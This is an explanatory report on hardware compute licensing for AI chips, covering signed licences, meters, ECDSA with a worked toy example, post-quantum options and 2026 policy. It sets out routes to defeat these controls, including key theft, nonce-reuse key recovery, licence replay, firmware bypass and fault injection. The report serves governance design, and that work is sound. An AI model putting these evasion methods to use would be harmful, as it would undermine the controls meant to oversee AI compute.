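# Licence forgery and key management in hardware compute licensing

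## How a compute licence works and how it can be defeated

Compute licensing is a proposed way of controlling the use of advanced AI chips. A chip built for it would need a valid digital licence, which would cover a fixed amount of work. Once the chip had done that much, it would stop or slow down until its owner obtained another licence. The issuer, which signs the licences, could be a regulator, the chip's manufacturer or a group of states. As far as public documents show, no AI chip on the market works this way. The evidence on how well licensing would work comes from published designs and from attacks on comparable products.

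A compute licence is a signed message, in practice a small file, that the chip itself reads. It is different from an export licence, which is legal permission to ship chips to a foreign buyer. A smuggler has to get round the export licence once, at the border, but whoever ends up with the chip would need fresh compute licences for as long as they wanted to use it.

An owner can defeat a remote off-switch by hiding the chip, shielding it and keeping it off the internet, so that no "off" signal reaches it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a deadman's switch, in which the chip runs only if it has recently received approval from the issuer and stops if none arrives.

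### The licence, the meter and the throttling action

Any hardware compute licensing scheme has three parts, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) calls the licence, the meter and the throttling action.

A compute licence states how much work a particular chip may do. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) gives the example of a file containing the ID of one chip, an ID number for the licence, and an allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the timer that paces a chip's circuits. At two billion cycles a second, the allowance would last just under six days of continuous running.

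The meter counts the work as the chip does it. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track running time, which makes it simple for regulators to write rules around them. A chip probably also has several clocks, and comparing them could expose tampering. The meter could instead measure other quantities, such as arithmetic operations, energy drawn, and data moved to memory or other chips. Heavy traffic between chips suggests that a job is spread over many of them, whereas a cycle count shows only that the chip was busy. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for many of these quantities. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of twenty proposed mechanisms, Ansari (2026) considers such counters the weakest basis for enforcement against a hostile owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware interfaces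 can reach them.

The throttling action is what happens when the allowance reaches zero. In Petrie's design, the chip halts. Other designs slow it to a fraction of its speed or limit a single capability, such as memory transfers.

### Keys, signatures and firmware

Anyone can type up a file that grants a chip 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, so the chip needs a way to tell the issuer's licences from forgeries. The main designs use a digital signature. The issuer generates a matched pair of numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. It computes another number, the signature, from the private key and the text of a licence, and attaches it to the licence. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact text, but can't use the key to produce a signature for a different text. If an owner changes one digit of the allowance, the check fails.

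The chip therefore has to store only the public key, which is not secret. It must store the key where nobody can replace it, because an owner who could substitute their own public key could sign their own licences.

In the designs that would be quickest to deploy, the check is done by firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip. Manufacturers already protect firmware with the same kind of signature. In a process called secure boot, the chip starts only if its firmware carries the manufacturer's valid signature. Petrie places the issuer's public key inside the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature protects that key too. Such a scheme depends on two private keys, the issuer's for signing licences and the manufacturer's for signing firmware. The alternative is to build the check into the chip's circuits, where software updates can't change it.

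In Petrie's firmware design, the sequence runs as follows:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its permanent memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before, that the allowance is a sensible figure (a negative one is not), and that the signature matches the issuer's public key.
3. If the licence passes, the chip stores its number as used, adds the allowance to the meter and begins work.
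4. The meter counts down with the clock. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it sends an error message and does no computing until a valid licence arrives.

The chips don't need a network connection for any of this, which is why it is usually called offline licensing. An owner can read the IDs off a room full of isolated chips, send them to the issuer by email or through a web page, and carry the licences back on a storage device.

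O'Gara and colleagues leave open how much work one licence should cover. With small allowances, a stolen chip stops working within days, but honest owners must renew constantly and a delayed renewal could idle a data centre. In a later paper, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, long enough for an operator to repair a broken connection or send the licences by another channel.

### Where the proposal came from

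In October 2023 the US Department of Commerce revised its export controls on AI chips and asked for comment on technical ways to support them. Two American research organisations supplied the main early proposals. One was the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) proposed "operating licences", enforced by a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, an up-to-date licence. CNAS compared this scheme to the product keys that unlock commercial software.

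Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a version of compute licensing in a 2024 report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms. As Ansari describes their scheme, a chip whose licence has expired falls back to 1% of its computing performance. The RAND team pointed to a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, through which customers buy licences that switch on features of processors they already own. This shows that a chip can enforce a licence in ordinary trade, but it is weaker evidence about security, because a customer who cheats Intel gains some processor features, while a state that defeats compute licensing might gain the means to train a leading AI model.

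These early proposals were mainly concerned with export controls. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader use, a "Compute Pause Button" with which governments or an international body could halt dangerous training runs by declining to renew licences. The paper names licence forgery as a key enforcement risk and rates the tamper resistance of offline licensing as low when firmware enforces it. Its remedy is secure management of the keys and licences that a chip can verify cryptographically. The paper gives this only one sentence, although it is where most of the difficulty lies.

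### Four routes to unlicensed use

Someone who wants to run a chip without permission can go about it in four ways.

An attacker may also try to forge a licence, which means making one that the chip accepts but the issuer never approved. Without the private key, this requires a weakness in the signature method or in how the chip checks the signature. Petrie lists quantum computers as one possible future source of such a weakness. The proposed signature methods are old and heavily studied, so this route looks the hardest from the outside. It would also be among the most damaging, because a break in the method would work on every chip that relied on it.

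An attacker can steal the licence-signing key or deceive the issuer. A licence signed with a stolen key is still a forgery, but the chip cannot detect it, and the thief can produce as many as they like. Deception gets the issuer to sign the licences itself. A smuggler might apply in the name of an approved owner while the chips sit in another country. An approved owner might also request more licences than they need and save the surplus in case the issuer stops signing. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof of use before granting more licences. This proof would be an attestation, a report that the chip signs about its own state.

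An attacker can reuse a genuine licence, which takes no cryptographic skill because a licence is a file that can easily be copied. Without safeguards, one licence could run a chip indefinitely, or run thousands of chips at once. The obvious defences are to number each licence and to name the chip it belongs to. Another is to tie each licence to a nonce, a value that the chip generates for a single request and never uses again. Numbering works only if the chip keeps a reliable record of the licences it has already accepted, and the chip's owner has a strong incentive to tamper with that record.

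Attackers can also leave the licences alone and alter or bypass the chip's licence check. They might load modified firmware, or an older version that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed. They might also feed the meter false readings, find a way of using the chip that avoids the comparison between meter and allowance, or disable the halting mechanism. Some of these attacks are physical. Fault injection disturbs a chip's voltage or strikes its circuits with a laser at the right moment, causing an error such as skipping the check. A focused ion beam, a laboratory tool for cutting and rebuilding microscopic wiring, can in principle remove the check from the circuit.

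The routes overlap when a thief takes the manufacturer's firmware-signing key. The thief cannot sign licences with this key but can sign firmware that does not check for a licence, and secure boot will accept that firmware. Petrie notes that an employee of the manufacturer could achieve the same result by slipping a backdoor into an official release. Even perfect protection of the issuer's key would not prevent either attack.

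For a regulator, the most important difference between attacks is how many chips one successful attack compromises. A stolen key works on every chip that accepts it, at almost no extra cost per chip. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a signed firmware release indefinitely on any chip whose owner has not updated past that release. An ion-beam edit compromises only one chip, and the attacker must repeat it for each additional chip. Petrie therefore gives priority to attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips over those that need delicate work on each.

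### The attackers

Most commercial chip security is designed to protect a device's owner from outsiders. Under compute licensing, the owner is a potential attacker with unlimited physical access to the chip. CNAS warns that designers of commercial security features do not usually plan for a well-resourced opponent with physical access. It counts companies trying to evade regulations as adversaries, as well as hostile states.

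CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and how much they fear discovery. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very worried about being caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care whether they are discovered.

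CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips, on which any interference leaves a permanent mark, could be enough where inspectors can visit from time to time. Ansari argues that governance hardware in general should aim for tamper evidence rather than absolute tamper-proofing, on the model of international nuclear inspection. That seems right for attackers who have something to lose by exposure. Tamper evidence offers much less protection against a government that has expelled the inspectors, because a broken seal will not stop a chip from running, and the licence check then has to withstand tampering without help from inspections.

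Petrie describes the attackers more concretely. The main case is a well-funded group outside government, such as a clandestine project with a billion dollars and hardware expertise, that wants to unlock chips in secret. The harder case is a nation state that has the chips and attacks them openly. It may have helped design or manufacture them. It may also know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptographic methods, and may already own the laboratories and tools for physical attacks. These two cases roughly match CNAS's covert and open settings.

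In both cases the aim is to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, which Petrie puts at 10,000 or more. A scheme can therefore succeed even if a skilled laboratory compromises a few chips. The figure makes sense because developers use so many chips to build the most capable models. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a leading system that used more than 100,000 H100s.

The clandestine project's budget of a billion dollars for 10,000 chips works out at roughly $100,000 per chip, and some of that would probably go on acquiring the chips. The project could not afford a physical attack that cost a million dollars per chip, but it could afford to spend $300 million stealing a signing key, because it would pay for the key only once. A nation state has no such ceiling, so a design that is adequate against the project may still fail against a state.

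### Policy in December 2026

American law does not yet require chips to hold a licence, but it is close to requiring that they can be located. The main measure is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). By November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed to enter the final version, though the text was still unpublished when Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has not yet voted on that version, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a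 century.

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track their advanced AI processors and to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. An earlier text, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce a year from enactment to require location verification on chips before export. Owners could comply through inspections of their premises, sworn statements, or a signal that the chip sends when it comes online, the news site Infobae reported in November, citing an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. The law would reveal where a diverted chip had gone but would not switch it off. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that a draft of the Act put off performance throttling until after a feasibility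 study and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist who co-sponsors the Act, wants to go further with a bill he plans to introduce next year. It would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would verify its licence before connecting. In a talk published as *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, Foster had already proposed first establishing whether a chip has been smuggled, then using a licensing mechanism to make it stop working. Issuers could use tracking to decide which chips to refuse, which would give the tracking some practical effect. The bill's text is not public, so it is unclear who would sign the licences or what kind of enforcement it would require.

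Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has moved towards tracking its chips while opposing remote control of them. In August 2025 it insisted that no secret backdoor in a chip can be good (Taipei Times, 2025). On November 30, 2026 it said it would require some foreign cloud providers that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying which chips a provider has and where they are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The announcement included no way to disable a chip found in the wrong place.

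The hardware is some way behind Foster's timetable. In April 2026 Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as plausible but lacking a working prototype, though Ansari rated extensions of existing security features as closer to ready. CNAS had estimated in 2024 that adequate hardware security would take leading firms 18 months to four years to develop. Firmware would be faster. Petrie thought a proof of concept might take three months and deployment a year. A licensing law passed in 2027 would probably have to start with firmware, whose tamper resistance Al Ramiah and colleagues rate as low.

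## Signing a licence and checking the signature

### What the licence contains

The example licence in Petrie's firmware design holds a chip ID, a licence ID and an allowance of 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. The licence ID is a serial number. O'Gara and colleagues propose starting it at zero for each operator and raising it by one with every new licence. Because the allowance is measured in cycles rather than days, an owner who slowed a chip from two billion cycles a second to 1.7 billion could make the licence last 6.8 days instead of just under six, but the chip wouldn't do any more work in total.

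Licences in the simple design have no expiry date, because the chip lacks the trustworthy clock it would need to enforce one. An owner can therefore keep an unused licence for months. Once a licence is in use, though, the chip in Petrie's basic version loses any remaining allowance when it loses power, so operators who restart machines often will need more licences than their usage alone would require.

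The issuer signs a string of bits, so the format must specify exactly how the fields become bits. If it simply joined the two ID numbers, licence 345 for chip 12 and licence 45 for chip 123 would both begin 12345, and a signature on one could be valid for the other. Fixed-length fields prevent this. The chip's check that the allowance is sensible guards against a similar error, in which the chip misreads a negative number as an enormous positive one.

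In 2024, Petrie expected that licences for a later, circuit-based scheme could keep the same structure, so that regulators would need only one approval process. The circuit-based design Petrie published in 2025 does not keep that structure. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip, and each one checks licences and controls a piece of logic the chip needs. Each block produces a nonce, and the issuer signs a licence for that nonce. The signature works the same way in both designs.

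### Elliptic-curve signatures

Petrie's main circuit-based design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), one of the most widely used signature methods. An elliptic curve here is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, with every calculation keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number p ("modulo p"). To add two points, one draws the line through them, finds the third point where it meets the curve, and takes that point's mirror image.

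Adding d copies of a point G gives the point dG. A computer can do this quickly even when d has 77 digits, because it can use repeated doubling instead of adding G one copy at a time. Finding d from dG is the discrete logarithm problem. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) describes this as impractical on large curves in general, but possibly easy on a curve that someone has chosen for a hidden weakness.

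The issuer and the chips share a curve, a starting point G and its order n, which is the number of additions after which G returns to the curve's equivalent of zero. The issuer picks a secret whole number d below n as its private key and gives out the point Q = dG as its public key. To sign a licence, it does the following:

1. It computes h, the hash of the licence. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed size, and changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated number.
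2. It picks a one-time number k at random between 1 and n − 1.
3. It computes the point kG and takes the x-coordinate modulo n as r.
4. It computes s = k<sup>−1</sup>(h + rd) modulo n. Here k<sup>−1</sup> is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by k and divided by n.

The signature is the pair (r, s). The chip, which knows Q but not d or k, checks it like this:

1. It confirms that r and s both lie between 1 and n − 1.
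2. It hashes the licence to get h, then computes w = s<sup>−1</sup>, u<sub>1</sub> = hw and u<sub>2</sub> = rw, all modulo n.
3. It computes the point u<sub>1</sub>G + u<sub>2</sub>Q and accepts the licence if the x-coordinate modulo n equals r.

The check works because Q is dG, which makes the chip's sum equal to w(h + rd)G. The issuer chose s so that w(h + rd) equals k. The chip therefore computes the issuer's point kG without learning k or d.

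### A worked example

All of this can be done by hand on a very small curve, such as y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17 with G = (5, 1). The multiples G, 2G, ..., 18G are 18 different points, and 19G is zero, so n = 19.

| m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mG | (5, 1) | (6, 3) | (10, 6) | (3, 1) | (9, 16) | (16, 13) | (0, 6) | (13, 7) | (7, 6) |
| (19 − m)G | (5, 16) | (6, 14) | (10, 11) | (3, 16) | (9, 1) | (16, 4) | (0, 11) | (13, 10) | (7, 11) |

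If the private key is 7, the public key is Q = 7G = (0, 6). The issuer wants to sign a licence whose hash is 10 and picks k = 3. The table gives 3G = (10, 6), so r = 10. The inverse of 3 is 13, because 3 × 13 = 39, which leaves 1 after division by 19. Then 13 × (10 + 10 × 7) = 1,040, which leaves 14 after division by 19, so s = 14. The signature is (10, 14).

The chip computes the inverse of 14 modulo 19, which is 15. Both u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> are 10 × 15 = 150, which is 17 modulo 19. The chip then computes 17G = (6, 14) and 17Q = (9, 16) and adds them to get (10, 6). The x-coordinate, 10, matches r, so the chip accepts the licence.

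Suppose the owner edits the allowance and the hash becomes 11. The chip computes u<sub>1</sub> = 13, while u<sub>2</sub> stays at 17. The sum of 13G = (16, 4) and 17Q = (9, 16) is (5, 16). Its x-coordinate is 5, not 10, so the chip rejects the licence. The curve is so small that one other hash, 2, would pass by accident. On a curve of realistic size, the chance of this is negligible.

### The cost of a forgery

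Anyone can break the toy scheme by looking up (0, 6) in the table and reading off 7. On a 256-bit curve, the usual size today, a complete table would need about 10<sup>77</sup> entries. The best known general method for an ordinary computer avoids the table and takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, which is roughly the square root of the number of entries. At a billion billion steps a second, this would take around ten trillion years.

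A forger could instead attack the hash function. If a modest licence and a generous one had the same hash, an approved owner could get the issuer to sign the modest one and then move the signature to the generous one. For SHA-256, the standard 256-bit hash function, finding such a pair also takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

By these figures, a direct attack is far beyond the reach of the billion-dollar project that Petrie takes as the main adversary, and of any state using publicly known methods on ordinary computers. The figures assume that the curve is sound.

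### Whether other states would trust the curves

Most users of ECDSA rely on curves that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2000. The curves, such as P-256 and P-384, are named after their size in bits and have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that the designers hashed an arbitrary number, called a seed, to obtain some of each curve's parameters. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, supplied the seeds without saying where they came from.

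Critics suspected that the NSA had tried seeds until it found curves it could break. The suspicion was reasonable because, as Cook notes, the agency did put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Under a licensing treaty, anyone who held a backdoor in the curve could compute the issuer's private key from the public key and license any chip in the world, and a rival government could not detect this.

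In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that one of its internal models had found the origin of the seeds in under half an hour. A program had generated them with lrand48, an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, using the time on the computer's clock as the starting value. The model detected that the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero in several seeds, which is characteristic of lrand48, and worked backwards to the starting times. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the ten recovered times fall between May 1997 and April 1998. The P-256 seed was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that began on August 16, 1997. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, confirmed the result.

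This makes a backdoor much less plausible but does not rule it out. Someone looking for a weak curve could have tried many start times, but a window of about a year contains only about 30 million seconds, so the secret weakness would have to affect roughly one curve in 30 million. Researchers have not publicly found such a weakness in nearly three decades. Anthropic could not explain the seed of one older curve, B-163, or the choice of starting point on most of the others. The starting point matters less, because the discrete logarithm on these curves is equally hard from any starting point.

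A government that distrusts the United States might still prefer its own signature standard. China, for example, has a national elliptic-curve standard, SM2. A joint scheme could avoid having to choose between standards by requiring two signatures on each licence, one under each country's standard, so that a backdoor in either standard would not be enough to forge a licence. Each chip would then need to check both signatures.

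### Failures in the signing and checking code

Known breaks of ECDSA in real products have come from mistakes in using it, and the one-time number k is the most notorious source. Suppose the issuer in the toy example signs a second licence, with hash 12, and uses k = 3 again. The signature is (10, 2). Anyone who sees it beside the earlier (10, 14) will notice that r is the same, and can subtract one signing equation from the other to remove the private key:

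k = (h<sub>1</sub> − h<sub>2</sub>) / (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>2</sub>) = (10 − 12) / (14 − 2) = 3 modulo 19

d = (s<sub>1</sub>k − h<sub>1</sub>) / r = (14 × 3 − 10) / 10 = 7 modulo 19

Division here means multiplying by the inverse. The same two lines of arithmetic also work on a 256-bit curve, where they take a fraction of a second and replace a computation of 2<sup>128</sup> steps.

Sony made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, which checked ECDSA signatures so that it would run only approved software. In December 2010 a group of hackers called fail0verflow told the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin that Sony had reused the same k across signatures, which let them calculate private keys. Within days another hacker, George Hotz, published one of the console's most important keys. People could then sign their own programs, which the console would treat as Sony's.

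Smaller errors in k can also expose the private key. In 2024 researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found that PuTTY, a popular program for logging in to remote computers, always set the first nine bits of k to zero when it used the 521-bit curve. About 60 signatures were enough to recover a user's private key. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M · jsrsasign* describes a related flaw in a JavaScript signing library, which could fall back on a predictable source of random numbers, exposing the private key.

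An issuer of compute licences would be unusually exposed to this sort of error, because it would sign a great many licences and every one would go to a chip owner, who may be the attacker. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security blocks each and two licences per block per day, which is two billion signatures a day. The usual remedy, and one of those listed in the jsrsasign report, is to use RFC 6979, a fixed procedure that computes k from the private key and the message without a random source. PuTTY also computed k by a fixed procedure, but a non-standard one, so the issuer would need to test the procedure too.

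The code that checks signatures can also be flawed. In April 2022 Oracle fixed a bug in Java versions 15 to 18 that Neil Madden, a security researcher, had reported. Java skipped the first step of verification, which is checking that r and s are not zero. When both were zero, u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> were also zero, the sum was the curve's zero point, and Java recorded its x-coordinate as 0. That equalled r, so Java accepted the all-zero signature for any message under any public key, and forging a signature took no computation.

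For compute licensing, the Java bug is the more worrying precedent. An issuer that misused k could correct its software and change its key, although the chips would then need the new public key. A faulty signature check would be in every chip. If the fault were in firmware, the manufacturer could issue an update, but owners who wanted unlicensed computing would have good reason to refuse it. A fault in the circuitry could not be fixed by an update. Test signatures give designers a good defence against known mistakes. Google's public collection, Project Wycheproof, already included cases that would have exposed the Java bug.

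### Intel On Demand

Intel's open-source Linux driver shows how signed licences worked in Intel On Demand, the pay-to-unlock programme that the RAND team cited as a precedent. The customer loaded an authentication key certificate, which gave the processor the key for checking licences, and a capability activation payload, which was the licence itself and named the features to enable. The processor stored both files in its own non-volatile memory, which holds data without power. If failed attempts to load a file exceeded a limit, the processor refused further attempts until someone restarted the machine.

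Much of this also applies to compute licences, including the storage on the chip and the check before activation. The processor could also issue a signed meter certificate recording how much a customer had used a feature, which resembles the proof of use that Petrie wants regulators to demand. But a basic On Demand licence was a single purchase that turned a feature on, and it did not expire after a week and stop the processor.

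The programme seems to be over. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the programme covered the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon server processors and is missing from the Xeon 6. Intel archived the programme's public code repository in November 2025, according to *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* in Tom's Hardware.

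### Licences based on shared secrets

An issuer can also authenticate licences without public and private keys. In Petrie's alternative design, each security block holds a secret 256-bit key, and the issuer has a copy. The block sends a nonce to the issuer, which encrypts it with AES-256, a standard cipher, and returns the result as the licence. The block encrypts the same nonce and compares its result with the licence.

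An attacker who reads the contents of a chip that uses ECDSA finds only the issuer's public key, which is useless for signing, but with AES the attacker finds the key that makes licences. If every block had the same AES key, reading one would unlock the whole fleet, so Petrie would give each block its own. The attacker would then have to extract thousands of keys from every chip.

Separate keys move some of the risk to the issuer. A million chips with a thousand blocks each would require a billion 32-byte secrets, which take up only 32 gigabytes. A thief who copied that database could license every chip in it, and could also steal the secrets from the factory that programmed them. Shared secrets are also poorly suited to control by several states, because a government that holds the AES key needed to check a licence could also use it to make one. ECDSA lets any government check a licence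 without giving it that ability.

Petrie also sketches a variant that uses no cryptography, as insurance against a breakthrough in code-breaking. Each block would store 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce would specify 50 of them that the licence must contain. After five years of monthly licences and some restarts, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 for a typical nonce. At one guess a second, 2<sup>25</sup> guesses take about a year. That estimate looks too long, because an attacker who gets a fresh nonce after every failed guess will sometimes draw one that specifies mostly known bits. The average chance of success per attempt is (3/4)<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 1.8 million, so the expected wait at the same pace is about three weeks. Longer licences or more stored bits would restore the security margin.

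### Quantum computers and the replacement of ECDSA

A large enough quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem quickly and so calculate d from Q. Nobody has built one. If someone did, the effect on compute licensing would be the same as if the signing key had been stolen.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists the quantum-vulnerable standards that NIST will retire and their quantum-resistant replacements. NIST will deprecate the old methods after 2030, meaning users may continue at their own risk, and disallow them after 2035. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* confirms that the old methods include ECDSA. The most sensitive federal systems must have quantum-resistant signatures by December 31, 2031, according to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable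 encryption* (2026). Earlier changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

Shared-secret licences would avoid most of this. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports NIST's view that approved symmetric methods, such as AES, should remain secure if they offer at least 128 bits of security today.

For public-key licences there are two main kinds of replacement. ML-DSA, NIST's general-purpose standard, relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Hash-based signatures, such as SLH-DSA and the older LMS, rely only on the strength of a hash function. All produce much larger signatures than ECDSA. The last column below gives the total for one chip with a thousand security blocks, each of which needs its own licence.

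| Method | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signatures for 1,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, P-256 | 64 | 64 | 64 kB |
| ECDSA, P-384 | 96 | 96 | 96 kB |
| ML-DSA-44 (smallest version) | 1,312 | 2,420 | 2.4 MB |
| ML-DSA-87 (strongest version) | 2,592 | 4,627 | 4.6 MB |
| LMS, about a million signatures per key | 56 | 1,772 | 1.8 MB |
| SLH-DSA-128s (smallest signatures) | 32 | 7,856 | 7.9 MB |

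In a firmware scheme with one licence per chip, all of these sizes are manageable, since even 8 MB per chip is easy to carry on a storage device. The difficulty would be in the security blocks, which have to be tiny. Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors per block, assuming a compact ECDSA circuit of about 9,000 logic gates. An ML-DSA checker would need considerably more circuitry and working memory. A hash-based checker is a better fit because it consists mostly of a hash circuit.

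However, each LMS key can sign only a set number of times, and the signer must never use the same internal one-time key twice, or forgery becomes possible, much as with a repeated k. An issuer signing two billion licences a day would exhaust a million-signature key in about 45 seconds. It could stack keys in layers to get more signatures, but the signatures would be longer. LMS suits firmware, which a manufacturer signs only occasionally, better than it suits licences.

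### Attacks found by AI in 2026

The newer methods have had less scrutiny than ECDSA, and one candidate, HAWK, was seriously weakened this year. HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme that had withstood two years and two rounds of expert review in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how an AI model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice after about 60 hours of work. This cut the number of steps needed to recover a private key in the smallest version, HAWK-256, from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, which ordinary computers can manage. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to restore its former security, which would remove much of its appeal.

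The attack is specific to HAWK and does not affect ML-DSA. No products use HAWK, so it did no damage. But licence designers should be concerned that finding it cost roughly $100,000 in computing charges and that the researcher who directed the search was not an expert on lattices. Petrie's billion-dollar adversary could pay for thousands of such searches and would not publish the results.

Anthropic's model also made an attack on AES 200 to 800 times faster, but only against a version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. Even then, the attack needs 2<sup>105</sup> chosen messages. Petrie's AES blocks would use the 256-bit version, which has 14 rounds, so the result does not threaten them.

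On December 2, 2026, the NSA issued a more serious warning, telling operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum methods. EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026) presents the notice as a response to future quantum machines and gives January 1, 2027 as a deadline for new purchases. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Signatures*, which promotes one vendor's products, adds that the NSA cited discoveries disclosed by AI companies and called them a significant threat. It also reports that eight large technology companies backed the advice the next day, while American agencies said there was no immediate and widespread danger.

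Nobody has officially disclosed what the companies found, and there is no public proof that anyone can forge an ECDSA signature. The best published attack still takes an estimated 2<sup>128</sup> steps. But the age of ECDSA is now weaker evidence that it is secure, and designing a new licensing scheme that relies on it alone would be risky.

### An algorithm fixed in silicon

Websites and phones can change their signature method through a software update. A scheme in firmware could do the same if the firmware-signing key is itself quantum-resistant, since an attacker could otherwise forge the update. Security blocks can't change their method at all, because Petrie builds the checking circuit and the public key into the chip's permanent wiring. This is meant to stop anyone from substituting another key, but it also prevents the issuer from replacing a method that has failed.

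If designers began now and needed two or three years, the first chips would go on sale around 2029. If they were used for five years, as Petrie assumes, they would still be running in 2034, well after NIST deprecates ECDSA. An owner wanting to escape the scheme could keep old chips until an attack on ECDSA became possible. Recording licences in the meantime would not help, since the attacker needs only the public key and a chip that still accepts it.

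Petrie proposes mixing methods within each chip. Some blocks would use ECDSA, others one of several quantum-resistant signatures, others AES, and a few no cryptography at all. Because each block controls logic that the chip needs, an attacker who could forge ECDSA licences would unlock only the ECDSA blocks, and the rest would keep the chip from working properly. Petrie's 2025 paper gives a detailed design only for the ECDSA version. The issuer would have to run several licensing systems side by side, and a fault in any one of them could stop a compliant owner's chip.

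## Stopping a genuine licence from being used twice or on another chip

A signature proves that the issuer approved a licence, but a copy of the licence has the same contents and signature, so it passes the same check. To prevent reuse, the issuer has to sign a licence that is valid for only one chip and one use, and the chip has to be able to check both conditions.

Prepaid electricity meters have had the same problem for three decades. Under the Standard Transfer Specification (STS), which South African engineers developed in the early 1990s, a householder buys a 20-digit code and types it into a meter, which supplies a fixed amount of electricity. *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, lists the requirements: codes should be hard to forge, and a genuine code should not work in the wrong meter, or twice in the right one. By December 2019,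 68 million meters in 98 countries used STS. It is probably the closest large precedent for offline compute licences, though attackers could have far more money to spend on defeating compute licences than on cheating an electricity meter.

### Tying a licence to one chip

The simplest defence against sharing is to put the chip's ID in the licence. The owner can't edit the ID in the licence without invalidating the signature, so they would have to change the ID in the chip instead. If that were easy, they could give thousands of chips the same ID and run them all on one licence. For chips that leave the factory without an ID, Petrie suggests generating one at random and storing it in secure permanent memory. The ID must be permanent but doesn't have to be secret, and the owner must be able to read it to request a licence.

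STS meters use secret keys instead. The seller derives a key for each meter from the meter's ID and a master key, then encrypts that meter's codes with it. Criminals stole vending machines containing master keys and sold electricity in competition with the utilities. To shut down one of these "ghost vendors", a utility generally had to change the keys in every local meter. Public-key licences avoid this weakness because a chip can compare two ID numbers without a secret.

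### Numbering the licences

Petrie's firmware design uses the licence numbers to stop the right chip from using a licence twice, which a chip ID does not do. The chip stores the highest number it has accepted in a monotonic counter, which can go up but never down. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any number lower than the last one. Taken literally, this rule would let an owner load the latest licence repeatedly, so the chip must reject equal numbers too.

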